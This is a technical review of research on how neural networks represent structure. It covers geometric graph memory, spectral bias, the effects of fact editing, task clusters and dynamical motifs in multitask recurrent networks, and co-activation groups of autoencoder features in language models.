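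The experiments used transformers, the design behind most language models, and Mamba, an alternative that carries a running internal state through the text. With the graph stored in the weights, both learned to choose the right first step for unseen leaves, on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes and with paths of 6 to 10 hops. Accuracy reached 100 per cent in some cases and was far above chance in the others. Chance is 1 in 10,000 for a graph with 10,000 arms.

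Inside the trained networks, a leaf's vector was closer to the vector of its own arm's first node than to those of the first nodes of other arms, even for arms that had no path examples. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the node vectors at their random starting values, the transformer still couldn't do the task after 50,000 passes through the data. They call this preliminary evidence that lookups are hard to chain. It also suggests that success depends on rearranging the vectors, although freezing them leaves the network with fewer weights to adjust.

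### A chain of seven nodes

A root with two arms of three nodes each is just a chain of seven nodes, which is small enough to work out by hand. We need the graph Laplacian, a matrix that takes a value for each node and returns the sum of the differences between that value and its neighbours' values. Its eigenvectors, like those of the co-occurrence matrix, are patterns of values, and a small eigenvalue means that the pattern changes slowly from node to node. The slowest pattern of all gives every node the same value, so it carries no information. The next slowest is:

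| | Leaf A | Middle A | First A | Root | First B | Middle B | Leaf B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0 | −0.43 | −0.78 | −0.97 |

Suppose each node's vector has only this coordinate. Leaf A's score with the first node of its own arm is 0.97 × 0.43 = 0.42, and its score with the first node of the other arm is −0.42. The correct arm scores higher, although leaf A never appeared with either node in a link example. In a lookup table, both scores would be 0.

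A network has the map only if it gives more weight to the slow patterns than to the fast ones. The chain has six patterns that aren't constant. The slowest favours the right arm, scoring leaf A's own arm 0.42. The third slowest favours the wrong arm, with −0.76 for leaf A's own arm and +0.76 for the other, and the fifth favours the right one by 0.34 to −0.34. The other three score both arms alike. If all six had equal strength, the contributions that distinguish the arms would cancel (0.42 − 0.76 + 0.34 = 0), and the leaf would match both arms equally well.

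With 10,000 arms, 9,999 patterns tie for slowest, but the networks' vectors had only 384 or 784 coordinates. A space of several hundred dimensions can still hold a huge number of almost perpendicular directions, so the networks can keep the arms well apart.

### Four explanations that fail

Training on individual links can be enough to produce an arrangement that reflects the whole graph. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained networks on the link examples alone, without the path examples, and leaves still ended up close to the first nodes of their own arms. The effect was stronger in Mamba than in the transformer. After a little further training on the first step, these networks also chose correctly for many unseen leaves, but this ability soon declined as that training continued.

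The networks should have room for a lookup table. According to earlier theory, a layer with vectors of m coordinates can store about m² links. With m at about 400, that is 160,000 links, while a graph of this kind with 50,000 nodes has about 50,000, or 100,000 counting both directions. Small graphs gave direct proof, as networks with frozen node vectors and one trainable layer memorised every link. The map also formed in a wide network trained without weight decay or dropout, two standard techniques that discourage a network from memorising its data, so it does not depend on either.

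Training found a lookup table sooner than a map. With frozen vectors, small but wide networks memorised the links in 2 steps of gradient descent, while the map took about 100 steps to form, or about 200 in some runs. This comparison slightly favours the table, because the two-step runs used a learning rate of 0.1, at which no map formed, while the maps formed at rates of 0.01 and 0.001. At those lower rates, a lookup table would presumably need more than 2 steps too. Still, Noroozizadeh and colleagues point to earlier studies that fit the same order, in which networks memorised single facts long before they could join them.

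The last candidate explanation is succinctness. Gradient descent often settles on compact solutions, but for a sparse graph a map is no more compact than a table. Storing a ring of 15 nodes as a table means recording each node's successor, which takes 3.9 bits per node, or 59 bits in all. Storing it as a map means recording two coordinates per node at about 2.9 bits each, or 87 bits in all. The overall size of the weights is about the same for both. Noroozizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that a subtler measure of simplicity, such as how little the error changes when the weights shift slightly, might still favour the map.

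### How the fast patterns disappear

To find out where the map comes from, Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed the middle of the network. What remains is a simple version of Node2Vec, a method for turning the nodes of a graph into vectors. It scores two nodes by the product Φ(u) · Φ(v) and has nowhere to put an ordinary lookup table. If V is the matrix of node vectors, one step of training changes it by

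ΔV = ηCV, where C = (D⁻¹A − P) + (D⁻¹A − P)ᵀ

Here η is the learning rate, D⁻¹A contains the correct probabilities for the next node, and P contains the network's current probabilities. C therefore measures the network's error.

At the start, the vectors are random and nearly perpendicular. If they are also long enough, each node matches itself far better than any other, so P is close to the identity matrix and C is close to a negative Laplacian. Every pattern in V then shrinks, and the fast ones shrink most. On a ring of 15 nodes with η = 0.01, the slowest informative pattern loses 0.17 per cent per step and the fastest loses 4 per cent. If C stayed the same for 100 steps, 84 per cent of the slow pattern would be left and 2 per cent of the fast one. In practice, C changes as the vectors become less perpendicular. Its effect on the slow patterns falls to zero first, so they stop shrinking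 before they disappear.

This preference for slow patterns is called spectral bias. Most earlier theories attributed it to outside pressures such as having fewer coordinates than items, as in Karkada and colleagues' word vectors. Here the fast patterns faded even though the vectors had 100 coordinates, far more than the graphs had nodes. The explanation isn't a full proof, because it relies on the observation that the patterns keep their shapes throughout training.

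It also doesn't explain why a map so often replaces the lookup table in a network with a middle layer, and nobody yet knows why. Such a network can use a lookup table, finds it sooner and saves nothing by switching. The transformers' maps were less tidy than Node2Vec's, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that the transformers store the graph partly as a map and partly as a lookup table. How a network stores a graph also depends on the settings. In one set of experiments on a ring, a network whose vectors started small learned a map without regularisation. When the starting values were fifty times larger and the learning rate was low, it learned a pure lookup table. Raising the learning rate or adding weight decay brought the map back.

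Some maps are also hard to recognise because the network puts neighbours far apart and nodes two steps away close together. This zigzag corrects a side effect of scoring by closeness. Every node is closest to itself, so without the correction it would be predicted as its own neighbour. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues added a link from each node to itself, the zigzag mostly disappeared. A plot of clusters from a zigzag network would group the wrong nodes, even though the vectors contain the graph.

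### Composition or better association?

The map lets the network judge closeness in one step instead of following a chain of lookups. Closeness alone isn't quite enough to solve the path-star task. In the seven-node chain, leaf A matches the middle node of its arm (0.76) better than the first node (0.42), so the network must also have learned from the path examples that the answer is always next to the root. It picks the node that is both next to the root and close to the given leaf, and this works even for leaves that had no path examples.

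This is a small piece of composition, but the condition about the root never changes, and association replaces the long trace. Like an edge based on co-activation, the score Φ(u) · Φ(v) has neither a direction nor a type. It is much better than a table of co-occurrences because it also gives the right answer for pairs that never appeared together, but it can do this because the question happens to be about closeness.

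Most questions that join facts can't be answered from the number of steps between entities alone, because the order of the relations matters. Ada's landlord's employer and Ada's employer's landlord are usually different people, though both are two steps from Ada. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) uses questions of this form, in which the input is an entity followed by a list of named relations, and describes such tasks as difficult for ordinary transformers to learn. *ImplicitHop* (2026) reports similar trouble with real facts. Three large language models answered only 37 to 64 per cent of two-hop questions correctly from memory, without writing out any reasoning, although they knew every fact involved.

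The path-star result also has narrower limits. On the large graphs, the network had to practise each link in both directions. Training on forward links alone gave poor results, probably because of the reversal curse, in which language models that have learned "A is followed by B" tend to fail when asked what comes before B. On smaller graphs, training in one direction was enough for the network to form a map. When every node along the arms branched in two, accuracy was above chance but the task was harder, especially if the test used parts of the graph for which training had included no path examples.

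All of this concerns medium-sized networks trained from scratch on meaningless symbols. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) argues that structured vectors can also support recall of facts with several kinds of relation. But it notes that in real language models the structure might appear only in the middle layers, particularly for names that span several tokens.

### Editing one fact damages others

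Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, used a graph with named relations. They arranged the same 2,048 entities on three rings, in a different random order on each. Each of the 24 relations specified a ring, a direction and a distance of one to four places, such as "two places clockwise on ring I". They trained a small transformer on random walks through this graph, and its internal activity came to form a ring with the entities in the right order.

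After training on many combinations of relations, the network was also right 79 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the ring, on pairs of relations that Nishi and colleagues had held out. Because the relations are named and the pairs are new, this is better evidence of compositional generalisation than the path-star task provides. However, the rings make composition easier. Moving three places clockwise and then two more on the same ring is the same as moving five, so a network with a ring-shaped code can add the distances, which it couldn't do with relations such as "employer" and "landlord".

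Maps also have drawbacks. Leaf A's score of 0.42 with the first node of its arm helps to find a path, but it is an error when the task is to tell whether a link joins the two. Saxe and colleagues' half-trained network made a similar mistake when it treated the salmon as able to fly. Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect geometric memories to produce such false associations, and to be hard to edit because the facts depend on one another.

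Nishi and colleagues had already found trouble with editing. They used ROME, a method that changes one stored fact through a small, calculated adjustment to the weights. Even when they corrected a fact that the network had learned wrongly, its accuracy on other facts fell by about 22 percentage points on average. They then inserted false facts, moving the answer one to four places round the ring from the true one:

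| Distance moved | Change in recall on an unedited ring (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | −2 |
| 2 | −67 |
| 3 | −75 |
| 4 | −75 |

The internal ring became more distorted as the distance grew, which Nishi and colleagues call representation shattering. They measured it by comparing the distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit. Among the corrective edits, this measure accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in lost accuracy (r² = 0.905). They found a milder version in Llama 3, where false facts about the order of the months distorted the model's ring of months and lowered its score on a general reasoning test, and both effects grew with the distance.

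The network may fail because it relies on the ring and the edit breaks it, but a larger edit might instead damage the vectors and the accuracy separately. Nishi and colleagues don't claim to have proved the causal link. Moving an answer three places lowered accuracy by 77 points on the edited ring and by 75 to 76 points on the others. If the edit did its harm by moving one entity on one ring, facts about that ring should have suffered most, so the edit seems to have damaged the network as a whole.

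### Maps that form within a prompt

A network can also build a map without changing its weights. In *ICLR* ("in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a square grid. They generated a sequence of words by moving at random between neighbours on the grid, then gave it to Llama 3.1, which had to continue with a neighbour of the last word. For each word, they averaged the model's internal activity over the latest 50 tokens and plotted the two directions in which the averages varied most. As the prompt grew longer, the plot took the shape of the grid, or of a ring when the words had been placed on a ring.

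Park, Lee and colleagues measured this with the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where hᵢ is the average activity for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activity. In the seven-node chain, the slow pattern that found the right arm has an energy of 0.69 (counting each link once), and the faster one that favoured the wrong arm has 5.44. Park, Lee and colleagues proved that if the activity minimises the energy without collapsing to a few identical values, the two plotted directions are the slowest informative patterns of the Laplacian. These are the same patterns that survive in Node2Vec. In Llama, the energy fell as the prompt grew, and it reached its lowest point shortly before the model became good at continuing the walk.

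When the words were the days of the week in a scrambled order, the usual weekly ring still occupied the two strongest directions, and the new ring appeared in the next two. The model followed the new order anyway if the prompt was long enough.

None of this shows that the model uses the map. It could continue the walk more simply by finding the last occurrence of the current word and copying what came next. Park, Lee and colleagues calculated how fast accuracy would rise if the model did this as soon as it had seen a word once, or twice. Neither curve fitted, though the model could still be copying less perfectly. They also altered the activity along the plotted directions, which affected accuracy, but they describe this test as preliminary.

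Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, checked whether such maps are useful for anything else. They call a representation "inert" if it is present but has no causal effect on the model's response. In four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, the maps formed as before. The models reliably continued a walk that was part of their own unfinished reply, but did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to name the next word in a new reply. The map was equally good in both cases, so its quality can't explain the difference.

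In a harder test, the walk was followed by examples that paired each word with the word two places below it on the grid, and the model had to apply this rule to a new word. On a grid of 16 words, the open models reached about 40 per cent accuracy at best. When Lepori and colleagues gave the coordinates of every word in the prompt instead of the walk, some models exceeded 75 per cent, so difficulty applying the rule explained only part of the errors. The models' activity also represented the grid less clearly for the words in the examples, where the models needed it.

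Larger models that write out their reasoning, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. These were leading models in 2025, and newer ones may do better. The two Gemini models that Lepori and colleagues tested solved the grid task almost perfectly when the coordinates were written out. They could apply the rule to a map given in words, but not reliably to one they had to infer from a walk.

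## Clusters of units in networks trained on many tasks

A graph stored in a network's weights consists of items and the links between them. To reason compositionally, a network also needs reusable operations, such as holding a direction in memory or picking the stronger of two signals. A network trained on many tasks could learn each operation once and use it across tasks, or learn it again for every task that needs it. Researchers can tell which happened by checking whether the same units do the same job in different tasks.

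### One network, twenty tasks

In 2019, a team of neuroscientists published the experiment on which most of this work builds. They trained a recurrent neural network, in which units feed back into each other so that activity can outlast the input, on 20 tasks taken mostly from animal research. The network had 256 recurrent units. It received directions through two input channels, each a ring of 32 units, along with a signal to hold still until it was time to respond. It answered by indicating a direction on an output ring. These are some of the tasks:

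| Task | What the network has to do |
|---|---|
| Go | Point towards the stimulus |
| Anti | Point away from the stimulus |
| Delayed Go, Delayed Anti | Do the same from memory, after the stimulus has gone |
| Decision 1 | Point towards the stronger of two stimuli on channel 1 |
| Context Decision 1 | Do the same while ignoring stimuli on channel 2 |
| Match to sample | Respond only if two successive stimuli match |

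Each task had its own input unit, called a rule unit, which stayed on throughout the trial. The rule units were arbitrary labels, so they didn't indicate that tasks such as Anti and Delayed Anti had anything in common. During training, the tasks came in random order and all the weights could change.

To see which units took part in which tasks, the team turned off the noise in the trained network and measured how much each unit's activity varied across the stimuli in each task. They called this the unit's task variance. A unit that responds the same way to every stimulus in a task has a variance of 0 for that task. The team divided each unit's 20 variances, one for each task, by the largest of them, then used a standard algorithm to group units with similar profiles. They found about 15 clusters in the network they examined most closely.

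These clusters group units by how much their activity varies within each task, not by co-activation. Suppose one unit has an activity of 1 for stimuli on the left and 0 for stimuli on the right, and another unit does the opposite. The two are never active together, but both have a variance of 0.25. If they behave like this in the same tasks, they belong to the same cluster.

### Removing a cluster

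The team then silenced one cluster at a time by setting its units' outgoing weights to zero. One cluster was specialised for the Anti tasks, and two others for decisions about channel 1 and channel 2. Another was involved in both simple decisions and decisions where the two stimuli came at different times.

The clearest results came from Context Decision 1 and its counterpart for channel 2. Some units took part mainly in the channel 1 task, some mainly in the channel 2 task, and a third group equally in both. Silencing the channel 1 group left the network unable to do Context Decision 1 but did not harm its other tasks. Silencing the shared group impaired all the decision tasks. The wiring explains these effects, because each task's rule unit suppresses the other channel's group, and both groups send their signals to the shared group, which makes the decision in both tasks.

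Such specific damage is good evidence that the network uses its clusters. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* describes similar lesions in networks whose units send brief pulses, as nerve cells do. In these networks, however, a cluster's importance for a task could differ considerably between input channels, even though the task was otherwise the same.

### Why some networks have no clusters

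Clusters don't always form. The 2019 team trained 256 networks with different designs and found between 2 and 30 clusters, the minimum and maximum their method allowed. The activation function, which turns a unit's total input into its output, made the biggest difference. Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), is never negative and has no upper limit, while tanh lies between −1 and 1. More than 80 per cent of the networks with softplus or a similar function called ReLU had more than five clusters. About 80 per cent of those with tanh, or a version of tanh that is never negative, had only two. The network type, the starting weights and penalties on large weights or high activity mattered much less, and the team couldn't explain why.

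Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained similar networks on 15 tasks in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* and proposed an explanation for the clusters. Computations that might interfere with each other need perpendicular patterns of activity, meaning that if you multiply each unit's values in the two patterns, the products add up to zero. If no unit can be negative, two patterns are perpendicular only when no unit is active in both, as with (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 3), so each computation gets its own units. Tanh allows negative values, so the patterns (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) are perpendicular even though they use the same two units.

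The explanation also relies on a penalty for high activity. Without one, units could vary around a high level of activity, much as tanh units vary around zero. The 2019 results don't fit this explanation perfectly, because the penalty had little effect on the number of clusters and the non-negative version of tanh behaved more like ordinary tanh than like softplus.

The grouping of units also depends on which tasks a network learns. Driscoll and colleagues found that trained networks used similar units for tasks with similar steps, but untrained networks did not, so the grouping was learned. They suspect that it reflects the shared steps. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes a similar result for 20 networks that each learned five kinds of choice. The networks used largely overlapping patterns of activity for four of the tasks and a nearly perpendicular set for the one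 that required memory.

Finally, clusters depend on how the network is allowed to learn. To compare two tasks, A and B, the 2019 team calculated each unit's fractional task variance:

FTV = (TV_A − TV_B) / (TV_A + TV_B)

where TV_A and TV_B are the unit's task variances. The result is 1 if the unit varies only in task A, −1 if it varies only in task B, and 0 if it varies equally in both. For the two context tasks, networks that had learned everything together had peaks at −1, 0 and 1, corresponding to the three groups of units described above. The team then taught networks one task after another, using a method that protects the weights most important for earlier tasks. Most units now had values near 0, with only small peaks at the ends.

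Protecting the weights seems to have mattered more than the order of the tasks. Networks that learned in sequence without this protection had a very different distribution, while networks with some weights fixed also had a single main peak. Recordings from monkeys doing similar tasks showed one broad peak too. So the sharp clusters may partly result from letting a network adjust all its weights to suit all its tasks, which an adult animal presumably can't do.

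### Parts that don't line up with units

A network with few specialised units may still have separate parts. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained networks on 11 of the tasks and compared Anti with Decision 1, which have no step in common. They counted a unit as specialised if its FTV was above 0.5 or below −0.5, meaning that its variance in one task was more than three times its variance in the other. In softplus networks, 74 per cent of the units were specialised, compared with 30 per cent in tanh networks.

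Saha and colleagues then searched for separate parts at three levels, each with more freedom than the one before:

- **Unit:** every unit belongs to task A, task B or neither.
- **Orthogonal:** the search can first rotate the axes used to describe the activity, then assign the new axes to the tasks.
- **Linear:** the search can also stretch and slant the axes, within limits, so the parts needn't be perpendicular.

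If task A uses the first of the two earlier tanh patterns, (0.5, 0.5), and task B uses the second, (0.5, −0.5), removing either unit harms both tasks. But if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, each task has its own axis, and we can remove one task's axis without affecting the other task.

In symbols, the search looks for a matrix Q that turns the activity h into

Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_rest]

It chooses Q so that a linear formula can calculate the right answers for task A from z_A alone and for task B from z_B alone. To test the result, Saha and colleagues set z_A or z_B to zero at every moment of a trial, converted the activity back to the original units, and let the network continue running.

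Their score takes the smaller of the two intended losses in accuracy and subtracts the larger of the two side effects. Suppose that removing z_A costs 60 points on task A and 10 on task B, while removing z_B costs 50 points on B and 5 on A. The score is then 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. If the result is negative, they count it as 0. For Anti and Decision 1 they found:

| Level | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
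| Unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The unit scores come from ranking the units by FTV. A more thorough search for the best way to divide the tanh units raised their score only to 0.08. The tanh networks therefore have separate parts, but these don't correspond to separate groups of units. Driscoll and colleagues had already suspected this, because tasks fell into similar groups in tanh and softplus networks.

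The linear search has so much freedom that it might create a separation that isn't really there. Saha and colleagues checked this with ten tanh networks that had to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. The search scored 0.26 on average, compared with about 0.001 for random matrices that stretched the activity by the same amounts and 0.01 for searches using shuffled answers. The separation must therefore depend on how these networks work.

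In the same networks, activity can carry information that the network doesn't rely on much. Saha and colleagues found a single direction that accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in the strength of the motion signal, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing a 15-dimensional part of the activity found by the linear search lowered accuracy on motion by about 39 per cent and on colour by less than 4 per cent.

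Composition requires a network to have separate parts and to reuse them across tasks. When Saha and colleagues compared Decision 1 with its delayed version, which needs the same comparison plus memory, the best linear score was only 0.05 with softplus and 0 with tanh. They had expected low scores because the two tasks overlap. But a failed search would also produce a low score. The method is better at separating whole tasks than at finding reusable steps within them, and it doesn't identify the step these two tasks share.

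Saha and colleagues also separated content from style in image models, and grammar from meaning in small language models. In these models, they only checked which images or sentences were close together in each part, and did not remove anything while the model was running. The results show that the information can be separated, but not that the models use it separately.

### Adding and subtracting tasks

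The 2019 team looked for reusable steps by representing each task as a vector. They recorded the network's activity near the end of the stimulus and averaged it over all the stimuli in the task. The step from Go to Delayed Go was very similar to the step from Anti to Delayed Anti, so one task's vector could be estimated from three others:

Delayed Anti ≈ Anti + Delayed Go − Go

"King", "queen", "man" and "woman" form the same kind of parallelogram, and here the step shared by the two pairs presumably represents the use of memory. The pattern appeared in many separately trained networks. The rule units are unrelated labels, so the networks must have learned the pattern from what the tasks require. This shows that the code is regular, but not that the network can use the regularity.

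So the team tried the same sum on the rule units, setting Anti and Delayed Go to 1 and Go to −1 and leaving Delayed Anti off. The network performed Delayed Anti well. It failed with Anti alone, and with Anti plus Delayed Go when Go wasn't subtracted. A similar sum worked for a delayed version of Context Decision 1, but the team couldn't get the network to do the matching task by combining the rules of three related tasks.

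This is better evidence than the parallelogram because the network acted on the combined instruction. Only the instruction was new, though Driscoll and colleagues describe the result as generalisation to new tasks. The network had already practised Delayed Anti using that task's own rule unit. The experiment shows that several instructions can lead to the same learned behaviour, but it doesn't show that the network can work out an unfamiliar task from its parts.

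### Dynamical motifs

We can know which units a task uses without knowing what they compute. To find out, Driscoll and colleagues studied how the network's state, meaning the activity of all its units, changes over time. While the input stays constant, each state leads to the next in a predictable way. A fixed point is a state that doesn't change. It is stable if nearby states move towards it and unstable if they move away.

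We can see how fixed points compute something in a network with only one unit. Let h be its activity and c a constant input, and suppose that h changes at the rate

dh/dt = −h + tanh(2h + c)

When c is 0, the unit has stable fixed points at about −0.96 and 0.96 and an unstable one at 0. A brief upward push from 0 sends the unit to about 0.96, where it stays after the push ends, and a downward push sends it to about −0.96. The unit can therefore store a yes-or-no choice, with the unstable point as the boundary between the two states.

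Driscoll and colleagues call such a pattern a dynamical motif. It is the movement of the state around a set of fixed points, and it carries out one computation for a given input. To store a direction rather than a yes-or-no choice, their networks used a ring attractor, a ring of fixed points with one for each direction.

To test whether two tasks share a motif, Driscoll and colleagues changed the rule input from one task's value to the other's in small steps and followed the fixed points. In our one-unit network, raising c from 0 to 0.2 moves the stable points to −0.93 and 0.97, and the memory still works. By the time c reaches 0.6, the lower point has disappeared and the unit always ends up near 0.99. Driscoll and colleagues take smooth movement as evidence that two tasks use the same motif. A sudden change suggests different motifs but doesn't prove it, since the fixed points might have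 moved smoothly if the input had followed another path.

They found that Delayed Go and Delayed Anti differed while the stimulus was present but then used the same ring to store the direction of the answer. Two tasks that sort directions into categories shared a pair of stable points, which recorded the category but not the exact direction. Anti and a version of Go that requires an immediate response shared no motif while the stimulus was on. Noise-free networks nearly ten times as large also shared motifs, so the sharing doesn't result from a shortage of units.

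Lesions linked the motifs to clusters of units. Silencing the cluster for delayed responses affected only tasks with a delayed response. In Delayed Go and Delayed Anti, the fixed points barely moved while the stimulus was on. The failure came during the response period, when the ring no longer rotated into the position where the output units could read it.

### Learning a task from old parts

If motifs are reusable, a network that already has the right ones should learn a new task quickly. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on every task except Delayed Anti, then froze all the existing weights, including the 65,536 between recurrent units. The networks still learned Delayed Anti quickly by changing only the 256 weights from the new task's rule unit.

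The more informative comparison used networks that had learned only two tasks:

| Tasks learned first | Steps available | Learning of Delayed Anti |
|---|---|---|
| Anti and Delayed Go | Reversal and memory | About as fast and accurate as after all 14 other tasks |
| Go and Delayed Go | Memory only | Slow and variable |

Both networks had already been trained on two tasks, so prior training alone can't explain the difference. The fixed points showed that the first network reused the reversal from Anti and the ring from Delayed Go. The second also reused the ring but had to learn a new way to reverse the direction.

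This is stronger evidence for composition than the vector arithmetic, because the network hadn't done the task before and Driscoll and colleagues could trace which old parts it used. Parts that speed up learning are useful, but the network needed practice on the new task, and compositional generalisation would require it to get the combination right without that practice. Reuse also fell short in two matching tasks with unusual motifs, where networks that could train only the new rule did worse than networks that could change all their weights.

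Yang, Ganichev and colleagues (2018), in *A Dataset and Architecture for Visual Reasoning with a Working Memory*, tested networks on tasks they had not been trained on. Their dataset, COG, has 44 tasks built from eight operations, such as selecting an object, identifying its colour or checking whether two things are equal. The network reads an instruction in English and looks at a short series of images. It might have to say, for example, whether the latest circle is the same colour as an earlier square. A recurrent controller directs the network's attention and memory, and can spend several steps on each image.

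For each of 44 tasks, Yang and colleagues trained ten networks on the other 43 and recorded the best network's score on the task left out. These scores averaged 85.4 per cent, compared with 26.7 per cent for guessing and 95.7 per cent for tasks included in training. A typical network would score lower than the best of ten, and some of the omitted tasks may have closely resembled others in the set. Even so, this is compositional generalisation, because the networks had not been trained on the omitted tasks. Their English instructions also gave them an advantage over the networks with rule units, by describing the parts of each task and how they fit together.

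The controller's units clustered by task variance, and a single direction in its activity separated tasks about shape from similar tasks about colour. Yang and colleagues call these analyses preliminary. Networks of this kind can also do new tasks, and the clusters might explain why, but finding both doesn't show that one depends on the other.

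## Clusters of co-firing features in language models

A language model has no fixed list of tasks, so researchers can't sort its parts by task as the 2019 team did. They sort them by which parts fire together instead. Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis*, tried this on image classifiers, borrowing the idea from neuroscientists who draw graphs of brain activity. Their co-activation graph has a node for every unit, including the output units, which each represent one class of image. They ran test images through a trained network and measured how closely each pair of units rose and fell together, using Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks instead of raw values. For the networks that classified handwritten digits and clothes, they kept only links with a correlation of at least about 0.3.

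The output units have known meanings, such as "cat" or "truck", which helps us interpret the hidden units linked to them. Horta and colleagues found that classes sharing many units accounted for most of the network's mistakes, so the graph reflects the network's behaviour. But the shared units may not cause the mistakes. Cats and dogs look alike, and this could lead a network both to use the same units for them and to confuse them. In language models, a shared topic can be misleading in the same way.

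### Code and mathematics in one group

Li and colleagues used features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b and 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They counted co-firing in blocks of 256 tokens, with at most four blocks per document. They then used the phi coefficients between features for spectral clustering, which divides a graph into a chosen number of groups in a way meant to keep strong links within groups. It uses the slow patterns of the graph Laplacian, the same kind that can be used to find the right arm of a path-star graph, and groups features that have similar values in those patterns.

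With two groups, one contained features active mainly on code and mathematics, and the other features active on English prose. With three, the English group split into features for short messages and dialogue, such as chat rooms and parliamentary proceedings, and features for long scientific papers. To label the groups, Li and colleagues ran 10,000 documents from the Pile through the model and noted which group had the largest share of its features firing in each block. The Pile records each document's source, so they could see which group dominated in each kind of text.

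Spectral clustering always returns the number of groups it is set to find, and code seldom shares a block with chat, so a code group isn't surprising in itself. The more interesting result is that features in the same group also tended to have similar directions, although the clustering had used no information about direction. Li and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- They clustered the features again, this time by the cosine similarity of their directions, and measured how well the two sets of groups agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the labels of the direction-based groups.
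- They trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's co-firing group from its direction, and tested it on features it hadn't seen. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that of classifiers trained on random directions.

These figures measure how unlikely the match is to have arisen by chance, not how close the match is. Suppose two methods each split 16,000 features into equal halves. If the labels were shuffled, the methods would agree on about 50 per cent of the features, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. Agreement of 60 per cent is rather poor, but it would be 25 standard deviations above chance.

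The tests rule out coincidence, but they don't identify the cause of the match. For example, the model might add the same small component to its activity whenever the text is code. If the features for "bracket" and "loop" both included that component, they would point in slightly similar directions and fire in the same blocks, even if the model never related brackets to loops. Shuffling the labels or using random directions removes this effect along with every other, so the real features would still pass both tests. The word-vector theory predicts something similar, since words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors.

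A stricter test would measure the match within a single topic. Li and colleagues did make a finer comparison, between each feature and its nearest neighbours by direction. Neighbours had higher phi coefficients than random pairs, and the difference was clearer in layer 12 than in layer 0. So the match doesn't depend on sorting features into two or three large groups, though neighbours may still share a topic.

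### Parallelograms hidden by word length

Li and colleagues also looked for relations between features, such as parallel steps from Austria to Vienna and from Switzerland to Bern. The four points form a parallelogram if the steps are equally long, and a trapezoid otherwise. The researchers calculated the step between every pair of features and used another clustering method to look for similar steps, but this first search found mostly noise.

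To find out why, Li and colleagues examined the model's own early-layer activity for pairs of words with known relations. These pairs rarely formed good parallelograms either. In layer 0, the step from one word in a pair to the other varied most along a direction that mainly reflected word length. "Switzerland" is much longer than "Bern", but "Austria" and "Vienna" are about equally long, so the two steps differ even though both link a country to its capital. They call such directions distractors.

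Li and colleagues removed the distractors with linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions that best separate pairs with different relations while keeping pairs with the same relation close together. The steps then formed much tighter clusters, one for each relation. But the method uses the relation labels, so it is designed to produce tidy clusters. The result suggests that anyone who already knows the relation can find a consistent step for it in the model's activity. It doesn't solve the problem with the original search, because they applied this correction to the model's activity and not to the autoencoder's features, so their concept graph still has no relation types on its edges.

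### Groups that only make sense together

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied much smaller groups in Gemma-2-2b and GPT-2 Small, an older, smaller OpenAI model. They counted two features as co-active only if both fired on the same token, so shared topics matter less. They scored the pairs by Jaccard similarity, but many weak links remained. They removed the weaker links by raising a threshold until the largest connected group had no more than 200 features. Most features ended up on their own, and the rest formed small groups.

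One group in GPT-2 has eight features for days of the week. Seven of them fire on one day each. GPT-2 has different tokens for "Monday" with and without a space in front, and the eighth feature fires alongside the feature for any day when the space is missing. To represent "Monday" without a space, GPT-2 therefore combines a Monday feature with a no-space feature that it also uses for the other days. This is a compositional representation, though a very modest one. The no-space feature's role is clear only from the group, because on its own it looks like a second feature for Tuesday. Clarke and colleagues found similar groups for months, for British and American spellings, and for pairs such as "German" and "Germans".

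In Gemma, features for "some of" and "all of" fire together on phrases with a meaning in between. The phrase tends to be "many of" when the "some of" feature is stronger, and "almost all of" when the "all of" feature is stronger. Clarke and colleagues call this composition too, but it only mixes two points on a scale and involves no roles, so it doesn't help with the binding problem.

Other features fire together because the text is ambiguous. GPT-2 has one feature for "how" in questions such as "How did you meet?" and another for "how" in phrases such as "how difficult this is". Both are active when the sentence could be read either way. A strong link in a co-activation graph can therefore mean that two concepts combine or that they are alternatives, and the co-activation score doesn't distinguish between these cases.

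Clarke and colleagues found these examples by looking for groups they could interpret, so we can't tell how typical the examples are. Some groups also have odd gaps. The months group has no feature for May. The autoencoder does have a May feature, but it isn't linked to anything. A group for number words in Gemma includes "two" to "ten" but not "one".

### Does the autoencoder create the groups?

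The designers of an autoencoder choose how many features it has. Clarke and colleagues compared seven autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 49,152 features. The more features an autoencoder had, the more independently they fired, and the smaller and rarer the groups became. The model was the same each time, so these differences must come from the autoencoders.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that this happens because a larger autoencoder has room for more specific features. A small autoencoder may have a "red" feature and a "circle" feature, which fire together on red circles. A larger one has room for a separate "red circle" feature, so the other two no longer need to fire together. They acknowledge that the composition seen in a small autoencoder may therefore reflect its size rather than how the language model works.

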